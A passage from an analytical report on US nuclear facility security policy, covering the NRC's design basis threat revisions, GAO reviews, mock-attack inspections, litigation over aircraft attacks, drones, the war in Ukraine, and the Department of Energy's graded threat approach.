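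| Weapons | One would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete; another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year | Dropped several but kept one that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s | Dropped that weapon and one more |
| Violent insider | Defenses would cost $2 million to $8 million per site, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept the insider | Kept the insider but let plants reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring employees |
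| Weight each attacker carries | None that GAO lists | Set a limit based on experience | Lowered the limit |

It looks bad for the NRC that its staff removed features the industry had objected to when, according to GAO, the underlying intelligence had not changed in the meantime. NRC officials replied that they had made the changes after further analysis of the intelligence and of what defenses were reasonable. GAO did not establish that industry pressure caused any particular change, and its evidence from drafts and interviews could hardly have supported that conclusion. It concluded that the process had created an opportunity for industry influence and the appearance of it. The staff also kept the violent insider and one weapon in the threat over the industry's objections.

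Some of the industry's arguments concerned attackers, such as whether terrorists were likely to build a very large truck bomb. A good argument on that point should change a threat assessment, whoever makes it. Other arguments concerned the defenders, such as whether a site had enough land for barriers. The staff gave both kinds of reason for choosing the smaller bomb, saying that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft and that including one would not be reasonable or practical. Because the same people weighed both considerations together, an outsider could not tell which had decided the matter.

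NRC staff normally assess the threat first and consult afterwards. The NRC said that after September 11 it ran the intelligence analysis and the consultation in parallel to save time.

The commissioners' own changes are harder to defend, at least their removal of two weapons. The staff had good evidence for including both. Investigators had found one in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other was easy to get and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. In its memorandum, the commission gave no reason for removing them. In their written votes, one commissioner considered the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States, which plants have not had to defend against since 1967. Another accepted that the threat had grown but wanted the staff to assess whether private guards could reasonably meet it. A third wanted to keep both weapons, and told GAO that he supported one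 of them because the defense against it was affordable.

GAO accepted that the commissioners could decide what to expect of private guards, but objected that they had never agreed on how to decide. The commissioners had asked their lawyers for a paper on what makes an attacker an enemy of the United States. The lawyers produced only an analysis, which the commission never voted on.

GAO recommended that another office collect the industry's comments, so that the threat assessment staff could work without them, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what is unreasonable to ask of a private security force. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed. It said that it had returned to its usual sequence, that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, and that their recorded votes explained their reasons well enough. GAO answered that it wanted only general criteria, and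 that different commissioners had used different criteria in their votes.

GAO later marked both recommendations as implemented. This seems fair for the first, because the threat assessment staff must now give senior managers an initial assessment before taking on any responsibility for outside comments, which another branch evaluates first. GAO was generous on the second, which concerned criteria. It cites the 2007 rule, which added new features to the threat and explained that the 1967 exemption was mainly about attacks that only a foreign military could typically carry out. But in the same document the NRC rejected "detailed, prescriptive criteria" because they would limit its judgment, and it gave no list of factors or weights.

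### What the 2003 orders required

The orders of April 29, 2003, gave plants a year to submit new security plans and another six months, until October 29, 2004, to carry them out. Power reactors and fuel plants with Category I material had to strengthen their guard forces, add patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the buildings and screen employees more thoroughly.

The commissioners also clarified that a plant must keep attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment but need not "defeat" them, because that might require private guards to use offensive tactics the law does not allow. They said they expected a period of "regulatory stability", with no major changes to the security rules while plants adjusted.

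### Twelve factors from Congress

The orders applied only to existing licensees, and their details were secret. The public regulation still described the old attackers. In August 2005 Congress told the NRC, in the Energy Policy Act, to revise the regulation and to consider 12 factors as it did so. The NRC published its proposal that November and the final rule in March 2007. This is how the NRC dealt with each factor:

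| Factor | What the NRC did |
|---|---|
| 1. The events of September 11 | Made the attackers more willing to kill or die, and let them attack in several groups through several entrances |
| 2. Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added cyber attack; kept incapacitating agents from the old text |
| 3. Several coordinated teams with many people | Added multiple groups; kept the number secret |
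| 4. Help from several employees | Removed wording that referred to a single insider |
| 5. Suicide attacks | Made the willingness to die explicit |
| 6. Attacks by water and air | Added boats and boat bombs; left out aircraft |
| 7. Large explosives and modern weapons | Removed the upper limit on weapons and added boat bombs; kept bomb sizes secret |
| 8. Sophisticated knowledge of the plant | Assumed that the attackers know which equipment to target |
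| 9. Long fires | Treated fire as a result of an attack and relied on its earlier orders |
| 10. Attacks on shipments of spent fuel | Relied on a separate order and planned another rule |
| 11. Emergency planning | Left it to other programs |
| 12. Theft of nuclear material | Kept a separate DBT for theft |

Congress had required the NRC only to consider the factors, so the agency could lawfully leave some out of the text. Leaving out fires and emergency planning makes sense, because neither is a trait of an attacker. Leaving out aircraft was much more controversial and led to a lawsuit. About 820 of the 919 comments on the proposal asked for barriers against aircraft.

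Those 820 comments did not change the rule. The NRC lists only one change made in response to the public, the addition of cyber attack, which a single comment helped bring about. This had little practical effect because the 2002 order had already required plants to address their computer weaknesses.

### The rule before and after

| | Before 2007 | Since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs | "Several persons" | One group, several groups, individuals or a mixture, through one entrance or several |
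| Thieves | "A small group" able to form two or more teams | The same as for saboteurs |
| Commitment and knowledge | Well trained and dedicated | Also "willing to kill or be killed" and able to identify the right equipment |
| Weapons | "Up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons | "Including" hand-held automatic weapons |
| Inside help for the attackers | An individual with active or passive roles | Active or passive help, with no number |
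| Internal threat | An employee in any position; for theft, also a conspiracy | "An internal threat" |
| Transport | A four-wheel-drive vehicle for saboteurs; land vehicles for thieves | Land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bombs | A four-wheel-drive bomb for saboteurs; none for thieves | Land and boat bombs, possibly coordinated with an assault |
| Cyber attack | None | Included |

Some of the changes only put in writing what the NRC had long assumed. For example, the NRC says that since the first DBTs it had expected attackers to be willing to die. The requirement to prepare for several groups of saboteurs was new. The proposal had referred to "one or more teams", and commenters pointed out that a plant could read the "or" as permission to prepare for just one. The final text therefore requires a plant to withstand each pattern of attack. Concentrating guards to stop one large group might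 leave other entrances undefended, but spreading them out might let a concentrated attack succeed.

Coordinating a bomb with an assault matters for a similar reason. In path analysis, a bomb that destroys a fence or wall shortens the route for the attackers who follow, leaving the guards less time to respond than they had planned for.

The NRC replaced "up to and including" with "including", which turned automatic weapons from an upper limit into an example. It can now specify heavier weapons without rewriting the regulation. The changes to the insider provisions also give it more freedom, but they leave the public with less information. The old theft DBT explicitly included a conspiracy between employees, whereas readers of the new one cannot tell whether a plant must withstand two insiders working together or only one.

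### What the NRC keeps secret

Besides the number of attackers, the public text omits the specific weapons and ammunition and the size of the bombs. Those details are in adversary characteristics documents, which accompany two non-public guides, one on sabotage and a classified one on theft. The public requirements for sabotage and theft are nearly the same, but the non-public guidance differs. According to GAO, fuel plants that hold material usable in nuclear weapons face the more stringent threat, partly because thieves have to fight their way out as well as in.

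The NRC can change the secret documents after one of its regular threat reviews, as long as the changes stay within the public text. Some commenters called this secret rulemaking. The industry wanted the regulation to incorporate the documents so that plant owners would have a say in any change. The NRC answered that the documents are guidance without legal force and that nobody needed to see them to comment on the rule. However, it had shown the drafts to the Nuclear Energy Institute and to two states, New Jersey and Illinois, which had the necessary clearance.

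Secrecy about weapons is easy to justify, since an attacker who knew what a plant had prepared for could bring something stronger. But it also hides how much cost affects the design basis threat. The NRC acknowledged that the law forbids it to consider costs when deciding what protection is adequate, and said it had not done so, but added that the relative costs of different ways to comply may influence the details in the guidance. After affordability came up openly in the commissioners' 2003 votes, critics had some reason to doubt that the NRC could consider costs in the guidance without letting them affect its decisions about adequate protection.

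### What the plants built and spent

GAO visited four plants and found that each had made substantial changes. They had put cameras and random patrols in the outer grounds, added fences and other obstacles, and built bullet-resistant posts with gun ports. These changes improve both parts of the path analysis formula by giving guards more time to respond and better odds in a fight.

Two of the plants planned to stop attackers before they entered the vital buildings. The other two also posted guards inside those buildings. One of these relied more heavily on its inner defenses, partly because guards posted outside on one side of the site could have received more radiation. It placed guards inside at points that attackers would have to pass.

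Because the blast from the larger vehicle bomb reaches farther, plants built a second ring of barriers outside the first, usually of large concrete blocks. One plant used boulders weighing up to seven tons. Guards in protected posts watched over the checkpoints where others searched vehicles for explosives.

The Nuclear Energy Institute put the industry's security spending since September 11 at more than $1.2 billion, or about $18 million on average for each of the 65 sites. The total covers all security improvements, not only those for the new DBT. The industry estimated that defending against a violent insider alone would have cost up to $8 million per site plus $5 million a year, which helps explain why it fought so hard over individual features of the DBT.

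The expensive new defenses still had ordinary faults. At one plant, sun curtains blocked the view from a guard post, and video equipment stood in front of some of its gun ports. At another, guards routinely let people pick up items that had set off a metal detector and carry them inside. NRC inspectors reported problems in 12 of the 18 routine inspections and 4 of the 9 mock-attack reports that GAO reviewed. GAO also cautioned that the plants had built their new defenses for attacks that resemble the DBT.

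### Mock attacks from 2004 to 2025

The NRC relaunched its force-on-force exercises in November 2004, just after the new defenses were due, and planned to visit each site every three years instead of every eight. In 2005, Congress required exercises at each site at least every three years. The exercises must simulate the DBT as far as practicable, and the NRC must reduce any conflict of interest that could affect the results. One obvious conflict was that Wackenhut, which managed the mock attackers, also supplied the guards at about half of the sites. The NRC responded that attackers did not take part in exercises at their home sites, and that the agency itself designed and judged the exercises.

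By November 2005 the NRC had tested 20 of the 65 sites, and it told GAO that they had generally done well. At one site that had not, GAO watched mock attackers enter the protected area in all three exercises and reach their targets in two, although problems with the laser equipment left it unclear whether the guards had already "shot" them. In two exercises, guards left their outside posts once they had accounted for as many attackers as the DBT contains, which left a hole in the fence unguarded. They could do this only because they knew how many attackers to expect, which guards in a real attack would not know. The company spent another $37 million over the next six months, and the plant then passed a second inspection.

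GAO noticed other ways an exercise could help the defenders. Sites knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and the attack usually came soon after the agreed period began. At one site, an employee on a safety walk made gestures that may have given away the evening's targets. Exercises also stopped as soon as the guards won, so the NRC often learned nothing about the inner defenses.

By 2025 a normal inspection consisted of two exercises, and active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command helped write the scenarios. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 18 inspections that year, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel plant. The NRC rated 30 of the 33 exercises effective, two ineffective and one marginal, meaning that the attackers destroyed part of a target set before the guards stopped them. It canceled three more exercises,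 two because of the weather and one because government funding had lapsed.

Ineffective exercises have been rare since at least 2018. The NRC counted two each in 2022 and 2025, none in 2020 or 2024, and one in each other year from 2018 to 2025. Before 2001, mock attackers had won at nearly half of the plants tested.

Plants have probably improved a great deal, given what they spent. But the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the older figure counts plants and the newer ones count exercises, and both the threat and the way of testing have changed. The newer results are also reliable only to the extent that the exercises are realistic. Each ineffective exercise since 2018 has led to a "green" finding, the lowest of four grades of significance, though the plant still had to correct the fault.

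This series of results will soon end. The NRC staff proposed in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) to stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective, because the labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios. Plants could also choose to write their own scenarios around targets and attack routes that the NRC picks, subject to its approval. NRC inspectors would spend between 144 and 208 hours on each inspection, down from about 393. The commissioners approved the changes in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum dated April 2.

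There is a reasonable case for dropping the labels, because simulated gunfire and pauses in the action can distort a result, and a company that fears a bad grade may argue about the test instead of fixing its defenses. However, the NRC staff acknowledged that people might see the new system as less independent and plants as less accountable for fixing their faults. The annual report to Congress will no longer contain formal outcomes.

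The staff also planned to adopt an industry-developed scoring method that limits how many features of the DBT the attackers may use in one exercise. They worried that this could make it seem that exercises do not test the full DBT. That would be partly true if the limit keeps attackers from combining everything the DBT allows, though two exercises can test different features. After the current round of inspections ends in 2028, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise that each plant conducts itself. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) also describes a phaseout of NRC-led drills by 2028.

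## The dispute over attacks beyond the design basis threat

A beyond-DBT threat is an attack stronger than the DBT describes, such as one that uses a larger team, a heavier weapon or an airliner. It could succeed even at a plant whose guards win every mock attack, and the operator does not have to defeat it alone. Since 2001 the NRC, the industry and their critics have argued over who must deal with a plausible attack of this kind, and whether a regulator may leave it out of the DBT.

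Much of the dispute comes from confusing two standards. The first is whether evidence makes an attack credible, for example because terrorists have carried it out or trained for it. The second is whether a regulator can reasonably expect a private guard force to defeat it. A truck bomb meets both standards, since terrorists have used truck bombs and a plant can keep them at a distance with barriers. A hijacked airliner meets only the first, because private guards cannot shoot one down.

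The NRC puts an attack in the DBT only if it passes both tests. The DBT is therefore the strongest attack the NRC thinks private guards can handle, which may be much weaker than the strongest attack it thinks could happen.

### Why the NRC stops at what private guards can do

The NRC gave its reasons for limiting the DBT in 2007, in its replies to comments on the new rule. Guards generally have access only to weapons that civilians can own. In 2005 Congress had let the NRC authorize some heavier weapons, but the most powerful would remain reserved for the military and the police. The NRC thought it unreasonable for the DBT to include attackers whom guards could defeat only with weapons they could not have. It also pointed out that there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine, so a DBT has to exclude some of them.

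The NRC also expected guards to keep fighting if a stronger group attacked, though with a "graded reduction in effectiveness". This is reasonable, but the reduction can be large. In the earlier path analysis example, a larger and better-armed team cut the plant's effectiveness from 0.72 to 0.45. That is much better than no protection, but far below the "high assurance" that the regulations require against the DBT.

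Several commenters thought that if private guards could not stop an attack, the government should take over the plant's security. The NRC has no authority to do that or to order troops to a plant, and it also opposed a federal takeover. It estimated that a federal force would need more than 7,000 people, over twice the NRC's staff at the time, and might well cost more than $1 billion a year. Private and federal employees at each plant would also have to share responsibility for the reactor's safety during an attack.

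Industry commenters wanted a firmer limit than the NRC did. They argued that the DBT already described the largest threat a private force could reasonably face, and that any increase would conflict with the 1967 exemption for attacks by enemies of the United States. The NRC disagreed. It defines the DBT by what attackers can do, regardless of who sends them, so an attack can exceed the DBT without coming from an enemy of the United States. If guards got better equipment, the NRC could strengthen the DBT.

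A standard based on what guards can defeat is less solid than it first appears, because that depends on how many guards a company hires, how it trains them and which weapons Congress allows. These are all choices, and the size of the guard force depends largely on money, although the NRC denied that cost had defined the DBT.

### The petition for shields

In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a nuclear watchdog group, petitioned the NRC to match the DBT to the abilities terrorists had shown on September 11, with a margin of safety. It also asked for "beamhenges", which are frames of steel beams, strung with cables and netting, that would stand far enough from the important buildings for an airliner to hit the frame first. Attorneys general from seven states, including New York, wrote in support, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the appeals court judgment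 that later settled the legal dispute.

The NRC received 845 comments on the petition, including 528 form letters. It granted some of the requests, several of which its draft rule already covered, but refused to add aircraft to the DBT or to require shields. It considered the shields unnecessary because federal agencies would probably prevent an attack and plants had plans to limit the damage. It did not argue that the shields would fail to stop an airliner.

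Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a community group in California, sued the NRC for changing the DBT without the usual public procedure. According to Public Citizen, that suit became moot when the NRC agreed to write a rule. The two groups then sued over the rule itself. New York State challenged it separately, and California supported the challengers.

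They mainly argued that the law requires adequate protection of the public, but the NRC's standard depends on what guards can reasonably be expected to stop. An attack does the same harm whether or not guards could be expected to stop it. They also argued that any limit on the size of a guard force must be based on cost, which the NRC is not allowed to consider when deciding what protection is adequate.

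By December 2006 the disagreement over aircraft had narrowed. Four groups, including Public Citizen, the Committee to Bridge the Gap and the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote to the commissioners to object to the final draft. According to one commissioner's reply, they now accepted that plant guards should not have fighter planes or anti-aircraft missiles. They wanted passive defenses such as shields. The NRC's point that missiles belong to the military does not answer that request, because putting up a steel frame does not require permission to fire on aircraft.

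The letter also complained that plants lacked adequate protection against large ground assaults, which shields would not address.

### How the commissioners voted

The written votes in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007) show that four of the five commissioners approved the rule, and the fifth, Gregory Jaczko, approved part of it and rejected part. Jaczko accepted leaving airliners out of the rule because the NRC had required existing plants to prepare for large fires and explosions.

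Jaczko objected to two gaps in the text. The rule mentioned a vehicle bomb, and he wanted it to make clear that attackers might use several, as press reports said they had overseas. He also wanted the DBT to allow for attackers who arrive by air, as it already did for land and water. A team that landed by helicopter beside a pump building would avoid the outer fence and its sensors, giving the guards much less warning. Jaczko did not claim that there was intelligence of such an attack, but he wanted the NRC to be able to add it quickly if some emerged.

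Jaczko agreed with his colleagues that private guards have limits, but he tried to define the limit as the point at which the government would have to promote private paramilitary forces. He did not think it depended on money. Much as GAO had, he asked the NRC to publish its criteria for choosing the attackers in the DBT. He also asked it to define an enemy of the United States in a separate rule, and he wanted designers to make any new plant able to withstand the crash of a commercial aircraft.

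Edward McGaffigan wrote the fullest defense of the rule. He argued that shields did not belong in it because the rule describes attackers and another regulation covers defenses. He also thought shields would add almost no protection "at exorbitant cost". He wrote that NRC research showed that, in the vast majority of cases, an airliner crash would cause a very expensive industrial accident without releasing radiation. Requiring shields, in his view, would mean requiring perfect protection when the law requires only adequate protection.

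McGaffigan estimated how many attackers a ground assault would need. Plants employed about 8,000 security officers at 64 sites, or 125 per site. Each site needed five shifts to cover the week and allow for leave and training, so about 25 officers were on duty at any time. He thought attackers would probably need several times as many people to be confident of winning, because the officers would fight from protected positions. Like the NRC staff, he expected the authorities to notice a group that large, since it would have to train together.

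This is useful evidence that plants have some strength in reserve, though fewer than 25 officers could probably join a fight at once, because some search vehicles and staff checkpoints. The calculation also leaves out surprise, explosives and help from an insider, which attackers use so that they need fewer people.

### Public Citizen v. NRC

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the NRC in July 2009. All three judges accepted the private-guard standard. Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall, writing for the majority, found that the standard predated 2007. The NRC had never set it out in one place, but the agency's earlier decisions had depended on whether a threat was credible and whether private forces could engage it.

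Hall then distinguished airliners from trucks. Attackers use a vehicle to get into a plant, where guards can fight them. An airliner is more like a missile, and after it hits there is nobody left to fight. Only anti-aircraft weapons could stop it before it hits, so defending against it was the government's job. Once the NRC had reasonably excluded aircraft from the DBT, it did not have to consider shields in the same rule.

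The comparison works for a truck full of gunmen but is weaker for a truck bomb, which is also in the DBT, may leave no surviving driver, and is a threat plants counter largely with barriers. The majority answered that the NRC had added vehicle barriers in 1994 out of prudence, beyond what adequate protection required, so it had no duty to do the same for aircraft. The judges also thought it reasonable to rely more on the government to prevent attacks from the air, where there are fewer vehicles and federal agencies watch them more closely than they can watch every road and waterway.

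The majority accepted the NRC's two grounds for finding adequate protection: other federal agencies would prevent most attacks, and plants could limit the damage from the rest. The law allows some risk, and in the Ninth Circuit's view an agency that relies on other parts of government to deal with a risk is not ignoring it. The court found no evidence that the NRC had based its decision on cost.

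In a footnote, however, the Ninth Circuit wrote that the NRC no longer had the very broad discretion it had won in the Siegel case to disregard enemy attack and sabotage, because the agency had since made DBTs part of adequate protection and Congress had told it what to consider. The NRC may leave defense against an attack to others, but it must show that it has considered the attack.

Judge Sidney Thomas did not think the NRC had justified its position on aircraft. The NRC relied on its own engineering studies, which it had not given the court even in redacted form. It did not mention the other studies in the record, all of which warned that some plants might not withstand an airliner. One, from Argonne National Laboratory, described a sequence that could end in "serious damage if not total meltdown". Another warned that even a light aircraft hitting a control building could lead to a meltdown.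 Thomas also asked why barriers were critical against truck bombs but not even worth considering against airliners.

Argonne's study dated from 1982 and another from 1974, so neither could account for the emergency plans that plants made after 2001, and they do not prove the NRC wrong. But Thomas objected that the NRC never explained why it disagreed with the studies. The majority replied only that the NRC's conclusion was not implausible, which may be enough in law but does little to show whether the plants are safe.

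### Limiting the damage

The emergency plans that persuaded the majority originated in the NRC's February 2002 order on large fires and explosions. In 2002 and 2003, NRC inspectors found that results differed significantly between plants, so the agency wrote more detailed guidance, asked plants to consider it by August 2005 and inspected every plant that year. It ordered further measures in June 2006.

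The duty is now in section 50.155 of the federal nuclear regulations, which requires plants to have guidelines for cooling the core and the used fuel, and for protecting the containment, after they lose a large area to fire or explosion. NORAD, the military's air defense command, also agreed to warn plants in real time of any diverted aircraft that might threaten them, so that operators could put the reactor in the safest possible state before impact.

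The NRC studied a few plants and found that an airliner was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. It said there would be time to act if this did happen.

The same plans would probably help less after a ground assault, because attackers who had beaten the guards could keep workers away from the pumps and hoses, whereas a crashed airliner leaves no attackers behind. The NRC based its assurance that there would be time to act on studies of aircraft crashes, so it is weak evidence about attacks by large armed groups.

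### The aircraft impact rule and its repeal

In June 2009, a few weeks before the court ruled, the NRC published a separate rule on aircraft for new reactors. Section 50.150 requires applicants to assess how the impact of a large commercial aircraft would affect their design. They must identify features that would keep the core cooled or the containment intact, and protect the used fuel, with less reliance on operator action. The rule did much of what Jaczko had asked for, but the NRC kept the airliner out of the DBT and described the rule as an extra margin beyond adequate protection.

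That description later made the rule easier to remove. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the NRC to put expiry dates on some of its regulations. The NRC responded in December with *The Sunset Rule* (2025). The aircraft rule attracted the most attention of the regulations on the list, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*. Six of the 15 public submissions contained serious objections to its removal. They came from three private citizens, agencies of Nevada and New York, and an academic institute. The NRC withdrew the part on the aircraft rule in January 2026 and reissued it on April 8 in *The Sunset Rule* (2026).

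Under its terms, the aircraft rule stays in force until April 8, 2027, and then lapses unless the NRC extends it, for up to five years at a time. The NRC has already left the requirement out of Part 53, its new licensing framework for advanced reactors. These were the main objections and replies:

| Objection | NRC's reply |
|---|---|
| Removing the rule could weaken safety standards | It was never necessary for adequate protection |
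| Section 50.155 covers the response to an impact, while the aircraft rule covers the design | The aims differ slightly, but section 50.155 is the one that adequate protection requires |
| The NRC relied on Part 53 before it was final | True, but its approach to risk could still inform the decision |
| Owners could later remove aircraft protection from their designs | They could, but only after evaluating the effect on safety |
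| The NRC had done no formal analysis of costs and benefits | It will do one and invite comments before it removes the rule |

The promised analysis is important because, under the text the NRC adopted, the requirement ends at the deadline unless the agency acts. The NRC has said it will publish the analysis and consider public comments before then.

The NRC expects that analysis to show that the rule's costs exceed its benefits. In 2009 it quantified the costs but not the benefits, which it described mainly as an improvement in knowledge. It also thought that applications for new construction permits or operating licenses were unlikely for 20 years, and it had in mind large reactors with strong containment buildings, for which most of the cost was in doing the assessment. Since then, companies have applied to build more reactors, many of them small or of new types that may lack such a containment,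 and protecting these against an airliner would cost much more.

If more companies build reactors, there will be more reactors to protect. A reactor without a strong containment costs more to protect because, as the NRC acknowledges, it starts with less protection. The NRC answers that such designs may be much less likely to release radioactive material and that a smaller plant is a smaller target. This could well be true of some designs, but finding out would require assessing each one.

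The NRC also says that better airport security and hardened cockpits since 2009 have made an attack less likely. The cockpits, at least, are a poor reason for it to change its mind, because its 2007 rule listed reinforced cockpit doors among the improvements airlines had already made.

Applicants will still have to assess the hazard from aircraft accidents near their site. But the frequency of accidents depends on things like nearby airports and flight paths, while a hijacker chooses the target, so a remote reactor with almost no risk of an accidental crash might still be worth attacking.

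### What stands behind the guards

The private-guard standard is much easier to defend if the government really does deal with the attacks it leaves out. The NRC called this a shared responsibility in 2007 and listed what each body contributes. Several of the limits in the table follow from how these measures work:

| Who | Contribution | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | Strongly advises pilots to avoid the airspace near plants and not to loiter there | A hijacker can ignore advice |
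| Military air defense | Flies patrols and warns plants of diverted aircraft | The NRC gave no time in which a fighter would arrive |
| Local police | Follow plans made in advance with each plant | May arrive after the fight is over |
| National Guard and state police | Have guarded the outside of some plants when officials saw a need | Are not there permanently |
| NRC | Receives reports from plants and runs joint exercises with other agencies | Commands no forces |

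Most of the protection against aircraft attacks comes before takeoff, from passenger screening, cockpit doors and air marshals, all of which the government runs or requires. Interception is much less certain. On September 11, fighters did not intercept any of the four hijacked airliners.

The government mainly hopes that the police or the FBI will discover a group planning a large ground assault before it attacks. If they do not, outside forces will probably arrive too late to affect the first fight. The attackers in the earlier path example needed five minutes to get from the fence to the pumps. Two commenters told the NRC that traffic and poor communications in large cities would keep help from arriving in time. The NRC disagreed but gave no response times. It described joint reviews of plant security, led by the Department of Homeland Security, that looked at how plants and local responders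 could improve. The NRC's own 1976 study had cast doubt on police response.

For attacks beyond the design basis threat, Jaczko wanted the NRC and Homeland Security to explore teams of federal, state and local police who would train together at nuclear plants and could defend a plant or retake it. His model was the national program that trains local firefighters and doctors to search collapsed buildings. The 2007 rule did not create these teams. They would rarely arrive in time to save the pumps, but they might clear the site soon enough for workers to restore cooling.

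Commenters also asked the NRC to say where a company's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The agency thought a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, because it wanted everyone to use whatever resources they had. That makes sense during an attack, but in planning it means that a company knows exactly which attackers it must defeat, while no government body has a comparable duty, with specified numbers and times, to defeat a slightly stronger group.

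### Drones

People developed this argument with airliners in mind, and it applies poorly to small drones. The DBT lists land and water vehicles but none that fly. A drone with a few kilograms of explosive is unlikely to wreck a reactor building, but attackers could use it to watch the guards, distract them or damage a camera just before an assault. By delaying the alarm or the guards, the drone would help attackers who are otherwise within the DBT.

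In September 2019 several drones flew over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona on two consecutive nights. That autumn the NRC concluded from a technical analysis that attackers with commercially available drones could not exploit any vulnerability serious enough to allow radiological sabotage or theft. That conclusion covers the drones on sale at the time, and both drones and their uses have changed a great deal since.

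Guards could stop some drones with jammers or shotguns, but federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and a private company generally may not shoot one down or jam its signals. In 2018 Congress gave counter-drone powers to the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, but not to plant owners. If the DBT can include only what guards may lawfully defeat, drones could become common weapons and still be excluded until Congress acts. Nets and screens over exposed equipment avoid this legal problem because they are passive defenses, like the shields that the NRC rejected in 2007, but much smaller and cheaper.

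### The war in Ukraine

The 1967 exemption was written with foreign militaries in mind. In March 2022, a military seized an operating nuclear power plant for the first time, when Russian troops took the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine after a battle that set a training building on fire. No private guard force could have stopped them, so the capture is not evidence that an American DBT should include an army, but it does make attacks by armies harder to dismiss as too unlikely to plan for.

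Much of the danger at Zaporizhzhia has come from damage outside the plant. Fighting has repeatedly cut the power lines that supply its cooling pumps. In the autumn of 2025, the plant lost all outside power for the tenth time and ran on emergency diesel generators for about a month. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 had already drained the reservoir that replenished its cooling pond. The backup equipment worked, which supports the case for planning to limit damage regardless of who causes it. However, all six reactors had been shut down before the long blackout, so their fuel gave off far less heat than fuel in a running reactor, and the staff had more time to respond.

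Drones have also hit nuclear buildings directly. In April 2024 one struck the containment dome of a reactor at Zaporizhzhia without endangering the reactor. In February 2025 another, with a larger warhead, broke through the steel shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl. Radiation levels outside did not rise, but in December 2025 the IAEA reported that the shelter had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material. Ukraine blamed Russia for the Chernobyl strike, and Russia denied it.

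The two drones differed too much for a fair comparison of the buildings. But engineers designed the Chernobyl shelter to contain dust and withstand the weather, not an explosion, and a single drone ruined it. Designers of reactors without a heavy containment would have good reason to study that case, whether or not the aircraft rule stays in force.

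## How the Department of Energy matched attackers to assets, 2003 to 2012

The NRC regulates civilian plants, but the US government also owns finished nuclear weapons and large stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy (DOE) keeps these at laboratories, factories and former production sites, and protects them under its own DBT. Contractors run the sites and employ paramilitary guards with automatic weapons and, at some sites, armored vehicles.

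Money influenced this DBT more openly than it did the NRC's. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) reports that officials at all levels said concern over resources had played a large role in the May 2003 version. Some called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against.

### One document, several attackers

The previous DBT, from 1999, required every site with Category I material to withstand the same fairly small group of attackers. The department had taken the group's size from the Postulated Threat, the intelligence agencies' classified estimate of who might attack a nuclear weapons site.

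The 2003 DBT set the size of the attacking group according to the assets at each site, which the department called the graded threat approach. Sites with a complete weapon or test device had to defeat a substantially larger group than in 1999. Other sites, including those that made weapon parts or stored surplus plutonium, had to defeat a smaller group, though still a larger one than in 1999.

With a few exceptions, each of the NRC's two DBTs is the same for every licensee it covers. A fuel plant with six kilograms of highly enriched uranium must prepare for the same public description of thieves as a plant with six tonnes. The NRC varies protection mainly by deciding which sites must meet a DBT, whereas the Department of Energy varied the number of attackers within the DBT.

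The department argued that terrorists would find a finished weapon more attractive than nuclear material. This is plausible, and the Postulated Threat itself allowed for a larger force if terrorists thought an important strategic goal required one. But some department officials, and one at the Pentagon, thought the number of attackers should not depend on the target. If a department wants to spend less on protecting a less dangerous asset, it can assume the same attackers everywhere and accept a lower chance of stopping them at some sites. That would at least make the choice visible. When the assumed attackers differ, a site that passes a test against a small group looks as safe as one that passes against a large group.

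The grading was also inconsistent. Terrorists who got inside some of the sites without weapons might be able to use the material stored there to make what the department calls an improvised nuclear device and set it off on the spot. The department's own oversight office argued that such sites should have to withstand the same attackers as sites with weapons, since the worst outcome was the same. GAO agreed and asked the department to reconsider.

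### How the 2003 attackers compared with the intelligence estimate

At sites with weapons, the new number was close to the lower end of the range in the Postulated Threat. At the other Category I sites it was well below that range, and about the same as the department had assumed in the early 1980s. The department's security office gave GAO three reasons:

| The department's reason | GAO's answer |
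|---|---|
| The Postulated Threat covered only finished weapons and test devices | Both the 1998 and 2003 editions also covered weapons material |
| It described the worst case worldwide over ten years, while the DBT looked five years ahead at sites in the United States | The 1998 edition had separated threats at home from threats abroad, but the 2003 edition did not, because of September 11 |
| It was a reference guide and not a policy | True, but the department had traditionally based its DBT on it |

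The last of the three reasons is the best, because someone has to decide how much risk to accept, and intelligence analysts are not the right people to do that. However, the department had copied the 1998 number exactly, then departed from the estimate in the revision after September 11, when following it would have been expensive.

The timing also suggests that the grading was not a response to the final Postulated Threat. The department introduced the grading in an August 2002 draft, but the intelligence agencies did not finish the Postulated Threat until January 2003, nine months late.

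### The revisions of 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2008

The 2003 revision took 21 months, during which the sites officially planned against a description of attackers that the department knew was out of date. Within hours of the September 11 attacks, the sites added patrols and vehicle searches. These measures cost each site between $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week, mostly in overtime, and the department's Inspector General found that they left guards tired and short of training. Most sites never tested whether the measures would stop a larger group of attackers. At one site the expense delayed the purchase of weapons that could stop an armored vehicle.

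GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) describes the next version, the Department of Energy's *Design Basis Threat Policy (U)* (2004), which followed GAO's criticism, pressure from Congress and a new review of intelligence:

| | May 2003 | October 2004 |
|---|---|---|
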